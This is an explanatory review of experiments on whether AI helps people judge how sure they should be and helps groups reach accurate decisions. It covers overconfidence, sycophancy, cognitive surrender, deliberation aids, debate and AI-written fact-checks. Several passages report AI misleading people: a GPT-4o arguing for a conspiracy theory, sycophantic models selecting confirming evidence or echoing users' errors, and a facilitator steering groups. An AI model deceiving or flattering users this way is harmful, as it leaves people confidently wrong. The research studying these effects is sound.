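A well-informed person should give up a belief when good evidence counts against it, and keep it when the evidence is bad. Costello and colleagues tested the first of these. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People could still be corrected after being persuaded, though the correction came immediately and they were told that the AI had misled them. A belief held for months, without any such disclosure, might be harder to change.

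Someone who believes the last thing they hear would also yield to a correction, so yielding isn't enough to show good judgment. A full test would use AI to teach people something true, then randomly give them either a sound objection or a misleading one. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing misleading objections in their third experiment, where the AI disputed correct answers that people already held with confidence. But people had reached those answers by themselves, so it is still unknown whether a true belief learned from an AI would hold up any better.

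## Does AI help people know how sure they should be?

An AI can make people's answers more accurate while making them worse at judging how accurate they are. Suppose Maya judges 60 out of 100 posts correctly on her own and thinks she got 65 right. With a chatbot she gets 80 right and thinks she got 95, so she now overestimates her score by 15 posts instead of 5. People use their confidence to decide when to look further, ask somebody else or admit that they don't know. If Maya feels sure of nearly everything, she has little reason to check the 20 posts she got wrong.

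Comparing people's estimated scores with their real ones is a simple test of calibration. Researchers also check whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They measure this with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that Maya was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence doesn't help tell her right answers from her wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. She could do well on one test and badly on the other, for example if she knew how many posts she got wrong but not which ones.

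### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They rated their confidence after every answer, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI solved an average of 9.5.

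People also overestimate themselves without AI, so that overestimate doesn't show that AI harmed the participants' self-assessment. In their second experiment, the researchers included a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Second experiment | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
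| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT solved more problems, and their estimates of how many they had solved were higher by about the same amount. Both groups were equally overconfident and equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. These results don't support the title that HIIT, a Finnish research institute, gave its summary, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

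The source of the overconfidence may still differ. In the first experiment, people thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.7. They may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on the study, adds that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work is a weaker sign of the novice's own skill.

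Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI removed the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. This conclusion depends on their statistical model. In the first experiment's raw data, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems, and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7. In the model, this difference comes from a bias that everyone shared, rather than from weak performers having a less precise sense of how they did.

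### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some, chosen at random, could also consult the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. In the fifth experiment, its answers appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

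| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
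| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They also gave fewer right answers (9.2% with AI and 27.5% without, across the unpaid groups). The number of right answers wouldn't have fallen if the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, so some people must have gotten questions wrong that they would have gotten right without it.

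Only the third experiment measured confidence. Unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. Those with AI rated it at 76 and were right 10% of the time. Among paid participants, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

Payment helped a little in the fourth experiment, where it reduced how often people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six and led them to give more right answers. Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. The published averages imply that paid participants lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign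 of this.

### Why the researchers chose questions the AI got wrong

People should say "I don't know" less often when they can ask a reliable AI. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so that good advice couldn't justify a fall in "I don't know" answers. They asked about details too minor for people to have written much about online, since language models learn mainly from text.

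This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust it about a film. With stronger models, that trust would often have been justified. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three were often right, except on the hardest question, about a character's car, which they all got wrong.

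The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't notice when an AI is asked about things it can't answer reliably. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or whether AI makes people overconfident overall. An average confidence of 76 would be about right if people using the AI were correct three quarters of the time, and too low if they were correct nine times in ten. Headlines such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* apply only to questions the researchers chose so that the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

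### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. For each puzzle, participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. The assistant was right about half the time.

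In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the harm the assistant did. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answers. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points. People who followed it may still have thought about the puzzle, since people also find these answers convincing when they think for themselves.

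The results for confidence are more worrying. People with the assistant averaged about 51% correct across both kinds of puzzle, about 5 points more than people without it, but their confidence was 12 points higher (77 versus 65). In a third experiment, people rated their confidence after every answer. They were about equally confident whether the AI was set to be right or wrong. Their ratings were still somewhat useful, because a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right.

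### How agreement creates false certainty

People can become too confident even when everything the AI tells them is true. A sycophantic AI tends to shape its answers to the user's existing views, for example by selecting evidence that fits them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this selection misleads even a perfectly logical person who doesn't know about it.

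Suppose a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers, and Maya sees 2-4-6. She thinks that two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the broad rule is "any even numbers". The broad rule is the true one, and one in five of the sets it produces happens to go up by two. To update her belief, she should use Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the narrow rule / chance under the broad rule).

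If the next set is 8-10-12, the narrow rule becomes more likely, because every set from that rule goes up by two but only one in five from the broad rule does. Her odds go from 1:1 to 5:1, so she is 83% sure of the narrow rule. After two more sets like this, her odds are 125:1 and she is 99% sure.

This is unlikely to happen if a neutral source draws sets from the true rule. Four times in five, the next set will be something like 2-8-14, which rules out the narrow rule. After one neutral example, her belief in the narrow rule falls from 50% to an average of 17%.

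Now suppose Maya tells a sycophantic chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it picks examples to match. She will see sets like 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so they aren't evidence for either rule and she should stay at 50%. But if she takes them for neutral examples, she will be 99% sure of the narrow rule after three. Her mistake about how the chatbot chose its examples is enough to make her overconfident, even if she has no wish to be proved right.

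Across a group, these changes in belief can cancel out. Suppose many people start with a 50% belief in the narrow rule, then half tell the chatbot they suspect the broad rule and half say they suspect the narrow one. The first half see examples drawn from the broad rule, so after one example their average belief in the narrow rule is 17%. The other half average 83%. The overall average is still 50%, so the group is no closer to the truth, though most people are surer of the rule they mentioned. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general if people suggest each rule with the probability they assign to it.

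### Testing the idea with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested this in an experiment with 557 people, using a puzzle similar to one the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated how likely it was to be correct, and then saw another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied the model's instructions.

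| What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | not given as a number |
| Chose sequences that fitted the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the task without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

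People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people using the model without special instructions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 13 to 34 percentage points. Most people in the random group still failed to find the rule, but they were much less sure of their final answers.

More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw sequences that fitted their rule. Even if the discovery figures also left out 16% of the random group, and none of those people would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

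The evidence is weaker on some other points. The gap between sequences that fitted people's rules and sequences that contradicted them was only 5.7 points and could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the model's default behaviour was equivalent to deliberately confirming people's rules, but they counted discovery rates as equivalent if they were within 12 points of each other, which is twice the default group's entire rate. The match in confidence is slightly more informative, though similar results don't prove that the model chose its examples the same way in both conditions.

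The puzzle is also abstract, and nobody had much at stake. Someone asking about a medical symptom might start with a stronger opinion or be more careful.

But users may not object to sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people more certain of their views and more impressed by their own intelligence. People also rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use that AI again.

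### When users' errors return as advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a more ordinary kind of conversation. They asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by usefulness in imagined survival situations, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final one. The researchers scored the rankings and the AI's advice by how closely they agreed with experts.

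People with worse first rankings got worse advice from the AI. On average, a first ranking contained about two items that the experts hadn't chosen. Each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more such items in the AI's advice (95% interval 0.05 to 0.48). The more of a person's errors the AI repeated, the worse their final ranking tended to be.

The pattern matters for calibration, although Koyuturk and colleagues didn't measure confidence. If Maya thinks a torch is essential and the AI agrees, she may count this as a second opinion. But the AI's agreement is evidence only if it might have disagreed. If it is partly repeating what she told it, she has counted her own view twice.

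The study can't establish that the first rankings caused the bad advice. People who ranked badly may also have asked worse questions, and some situations may have been hard for both people and the AI. A tendency to agree may not explain the AI's errors either. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that language models tend to reuse whatever is prominent in a conversation, which would produce the same result.

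### Which remedies have researchers tested?

**Payment with feedback.** In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for other people, and followed its right answers slightly more often. But they also did much better without AI, getting 64% of puzzles right compared with 42%. When the AI was wrong, they scored 19 percentage points below their unaided level, while the others scored 12 points below theirs. Payment and feedback therefore improved performance without reducing the harm from bad advice, and had no detectable effect on confidence. Payment always came with feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though feedback alone made people warier of a bad adviser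 in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

**Paying people to assess themselves accurately** had no visible effect in the LSAT study. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems when a good estimate could earn them a 50 pence bonus, and by 3.5 in the earlier experiment without one. A larger bonus might work better.

**Prompting people to reflect** has also not helped so far. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a trial with 704 people, some of whom received feedback meant to make them think about their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both. Neither made a detectable difference to how well people predicted their scores on a final six-question test. People in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions. Overconfidence is therefore not universal, and making these people doubt themselves more would have made their predictions worse.

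**Teaching people about AI** may change how they use it without improving their judgment. Koyuturk and colleagues showed all participants a video that warned about sycophancy, then taught about half of them to leave their assumptions out of their questions, ask for criticism and request evidence. The others learned general tips for writing prompts. After the extra training, the AI was less likely to put people's wrong items in the exact same positions in its ranking, but it repeated about as many of those items as before. The final rankings didn't improve detectably. Some of the drop in matching positions may be regression to the mean, because the trained group had started with more mirroring on a related measure.

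Technical knowledge of AI may not prevent overconfidence either. In both LSAT experiments, people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2). Because the ratings were self-reported, this may only show that people who are confident about one thing tend to be confident about others.

**Having the AI state its uncertainty** is the most direct remedy, because people can't easily tell when an AI is guessing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares showing people an AI's answers to LSAT questions alone, with a probability for each option, or with an explanation written by an AI or an expert. Its subtitle, *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, suggests that no one format is best for every task.

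An AI's stated uncertainty also helps people only if its probabilities are accurate. In the film experiments, the AI gave wrong answers and people became very sure of them. The researchers could repeat those experiments with an AI that sometimes says "I don't know", to find out whether people would say it too.

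## Does AI help groups reach more accurate judgments?

An AI can make a group such as a jury, medical team or electorate less accurate even while it makes every member more accurate. This can happen because members' mistakes partly cancel out when they differ, but not when the AI has led everyone to make the same mistake.

Suppose Maya and three friends guess what percentage of households in their city own a car. The true figure is 40%. Each then asks a chatbot, gets the answer 50%, and moves their guess towards it.

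| | Guesses | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22, 30, 54, 62 | 42 | 276 | 272 | 4 |
| After | 46, 49, 51, 54 | 50 | 108.5 | 8.5 | 100 |

All four friends end up closer to the truth, yet their average is now off by 10 points instead of 2. The *spread* is the average squared distance between the guesses and the group's own average. The last three columns follow the general form of the rule for averaging two forecasts:

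squared error of the group's average = members' average squared error − spread.

The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of the group's average guess plus the spread, which is the average squared distance of members' guesses from that average. This is because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross term is zero because people's differences from their own average add up to zero. An AI therefore improves the group's average only if it reduces members' average squared error by more than it reduces their spread. Here members' average squared error fell by 167.5 and their spread fell by 263.5, so the group's squared error rose by 96.

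Berger and colleagues note that majority voting depends on people doing better than chance and on their errors not being strongly correlated. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three instead copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 75%.

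*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of influence on people's guesses, a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Members of a group may not realise they all asked the same one. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI assistance harmed crowd forecasts, but their study used only six questions.

### Finding common ground

The best-known attempt to help groups with AI aims at agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with small groups of British adults, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election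 to choose which to show. Members ranked these statements and criticized the winner in writing, and the system used their criticisms to write revised versions.

People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine does better than professional mediators. People also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two thirds of the time.

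Group members' views also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly equivalent to one person in every five groups switching to the majority. It didn't rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Views converged by a similar amount in rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from the procedure rather than from the AI.

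But a group can reach agreement without becoming more accurate. If Maya and her friends had all adopted their original average of 42%, each of them would have been closer to the truth, but the group's answer would have been no more accurate than before. If they had agreed on 60%, it would have been much worse. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Their virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. People may also endorse a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding it as a deep personal belief.

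### Better reasons

Some later studies measure the quality of a discussion instead of how much people agree. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before a three-person discussion of a disputed policy. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot took no part in the discussion.

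The researchers scored each discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores for giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference.

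This is a rare case of a group doing better after the AI has gone, although only minutes after. But the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with another model's and checked 108 messages by hand, which only partly addresses this concern. The index also doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a careful, respectful argument based on a false statistic can score well.

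*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) has the same limitation. It tested a bot that added missing arguments to discussions of AI in healthcare, and measured how many different arguments each person made, but not whether the arguments were sound.

A more direct approach is to test what people know before and after they deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists knowledge gain among the established measures of deliberation, but few experiments with AI seem to have measured it. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes one that does, with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026.

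### Getting people to share what they know

Researchers can score a group's decision by giving the group a problem with a known answer. In a *hidden profile* task, each member has some information that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining it. Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a task of this kind. Each group used an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early consensus. GPT-5 wasn't given the correct choice or the information that members held, so it couldn't supply the answer.

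| | Groups that chose correctly | Private facts shared about the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| AI messaged each person privately | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| AI messaged the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

The AI raised the success rate by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 41), calculated from the counts. It is less clear why the AI helped, because both versions helped equally but only the groups with a shared facilitator revealed detectably more private facts.

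Part of the gain may come from how the researchers counted success. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for any candidate. The AI may have persuaded some lone dissenters to join a majority that was already right. That matters for a hiring committee that needs a unanimous decision, but people's individual judgments would then have improved by less than 24 points. The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone hadn't cast a final vote, which could bias the comparison if the AI affected who finished.

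Other experiments with AI facilitators have had weaker results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator led groups to share more information, but Córdova and colleagues describe that research as showing no reliable gain in accuracy. Somebody still has to put the shared facts together. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities. AI facilitation had no significant effect on consensus and pushed some groups towards particular charities, yet people preferred having it, so a group's satisfaction with its facilitator is a poor measure of whether the facilitator helped.

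Córdova and colleagues didn't retest the groups without the AI. They warn that groups could come to rely on this kind of help and lose some of their ability to organise themselves.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

In another approach, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or group judges which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

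Early tests of debate gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In this setup, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Carro and colleagues note that when debaters have no hidden text, judges haven't consistently been more accurate with debate than without it. The benefit may therefore depend on whether debaters can show the judge evidence.

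Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a single AI adviser in their experiment on COVID-19 claims. The effect depended on what people believed beforehand.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | from 63.4% to 55.9% | from 64.2% to 71.1% |
| Sceptical | from 59.3% to 64.3% | from 62.0% to 69.0% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs by about 7 points. Among people with mainstream beliefs, it had a 15-point advantage over the single adviser, about half because debate helped them and half because the adviser misled them. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with the adviser and 9% of sessions with debaters. Among sceptics, the final difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

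Debate also improved calibration. People's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after talking to one adviser and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because it was designed to be wrong half the time. An ordinary chatbot gives the answer it finds most likely, and on many questions someone who copied a good chatbot's answers would be right far more than 70% of the time. Debate is more useful when nobody knows whether to trust the AI, which is the situation it was meant for.

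Carro and colleagues tested groups of human judges in 2026. Judges were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after discussing it with other judges. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 65.3% of the time. The paper presents voting as the method with the largest gain, about 19 points, but that gain includes the effect of reading the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so voting itself added only 1 to 4 points.

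It is unclear whether watching debates makes people better at judging later questions. Rahman and colleagues compared people's answers to the same claim before and after each debate, and Carro and colleagues' test with related questions was inconclusive.

### Doctors and models with different errors

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that mixed groups can beat both people and AI. The researchers took 2,133 written medical cases and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, then asked five language models for their own lists. They combined the lists by computer, giving each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, with more weight for sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

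This method can find the right answer even when nobody ranked it first. Suppose a patient has malaria and all lists have equal weight. One doctor lists flu and then malaria, another lists typhoid and then malaria, and a model lists dengue and then malaria. Malaria gets half a point from each list, for a total of 1.5, and the other diseases get 1 point each, so the group's diagnosis is malaria.

Groups of doctors and models together did better than doctors alone, models alone, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five doctors did so 55% to 65% of the time. Two models were also more likely to make the same mistake than a doctor and a model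 were, which is why a doctor could add something another model couldn't.

This seems to conflict with Berger and colleagues' finding that on yes-or-no tasks, using a second person to break ties between a person and an AI was less accurate than using the AI alone. The kind of question may explain the difference. Two people who get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but a diagnosis can be wrong in thousands of ways, so wrong diagnoses are less likely to match than correct ones.

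Nobody in Zöller and colleagues' study saw anyone else's answer, so the study shows that combining judgments improves accuracy, but not that doctors learned anything or would use the combined list well. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and adding doctors helped the best model least.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes that doctors can correct. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. All five gave the wrong first diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor whose answer the researchers had was also wrong. Eight cases are too few to generalise from, but a team most needs someone who thinks differently in cases like these. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that one reason for shared errors is that models trained on medical texts may absorb the habits of thought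 that mislead doctors. It recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases before assuming that each will catch the other's mistakes.

### Fact-checks written by AI and rated by a crowd

The largest field test of AI in group judgment is on the social network X. Its Community Notes programme lets users write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate notes.

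In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, report that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had risen 86%.

Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as additional to human ones, but their figures suggest that this is only partly true. If that AI writer still had a 52% share in September, the number of notes from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth since AI writers arrived. People may have stopped writing notes on posts where an AI had already written one, although other changes on X could also explain the fall.

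Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts on X. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political views, especially on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI usually had to wait for users to flag a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings.

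These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Raters credited the AI's notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human ones. But when explaining negative ratings, they marked the AI's notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They were also more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because the AI had treated a joke as a factual claim. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that result covers one subject and doesn't show how accurate AI notes are.

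AI could help most by getting notes out sooner. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research that found notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened, and that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Faster notes can reach more readers, but these studies don't test whether the notes make readers' beliefs more accurate or make readers better at judging posts without notes.

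### Does AI make people think alike?

When one AI writes half of the notes that people see, its mistakes can reach everyone at once. AI could also narrow the range of people's opinions more generally, but there seems to be no good field evidence yet that it has. The closest results are about writing. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more similar to each other. Stories have no right answer, though, so this doesn't show that AI also makes people's errors more alike.

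In the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, separate groups discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier to enter Britain as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements from the AI had caused such shifts, but their estimate pointed weakly towards such an effect and was too imprecise to rule it out (p = 0.15). The groups may also have moved together because they found the same arguments convincing.

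An experiment could separate these explanations by giving members of some groups the same AI and members of other groups different ones, then asking everyone questions with known answers. If sharing an AI is the problem, members of the groups that share one should make more of the same mistakes.
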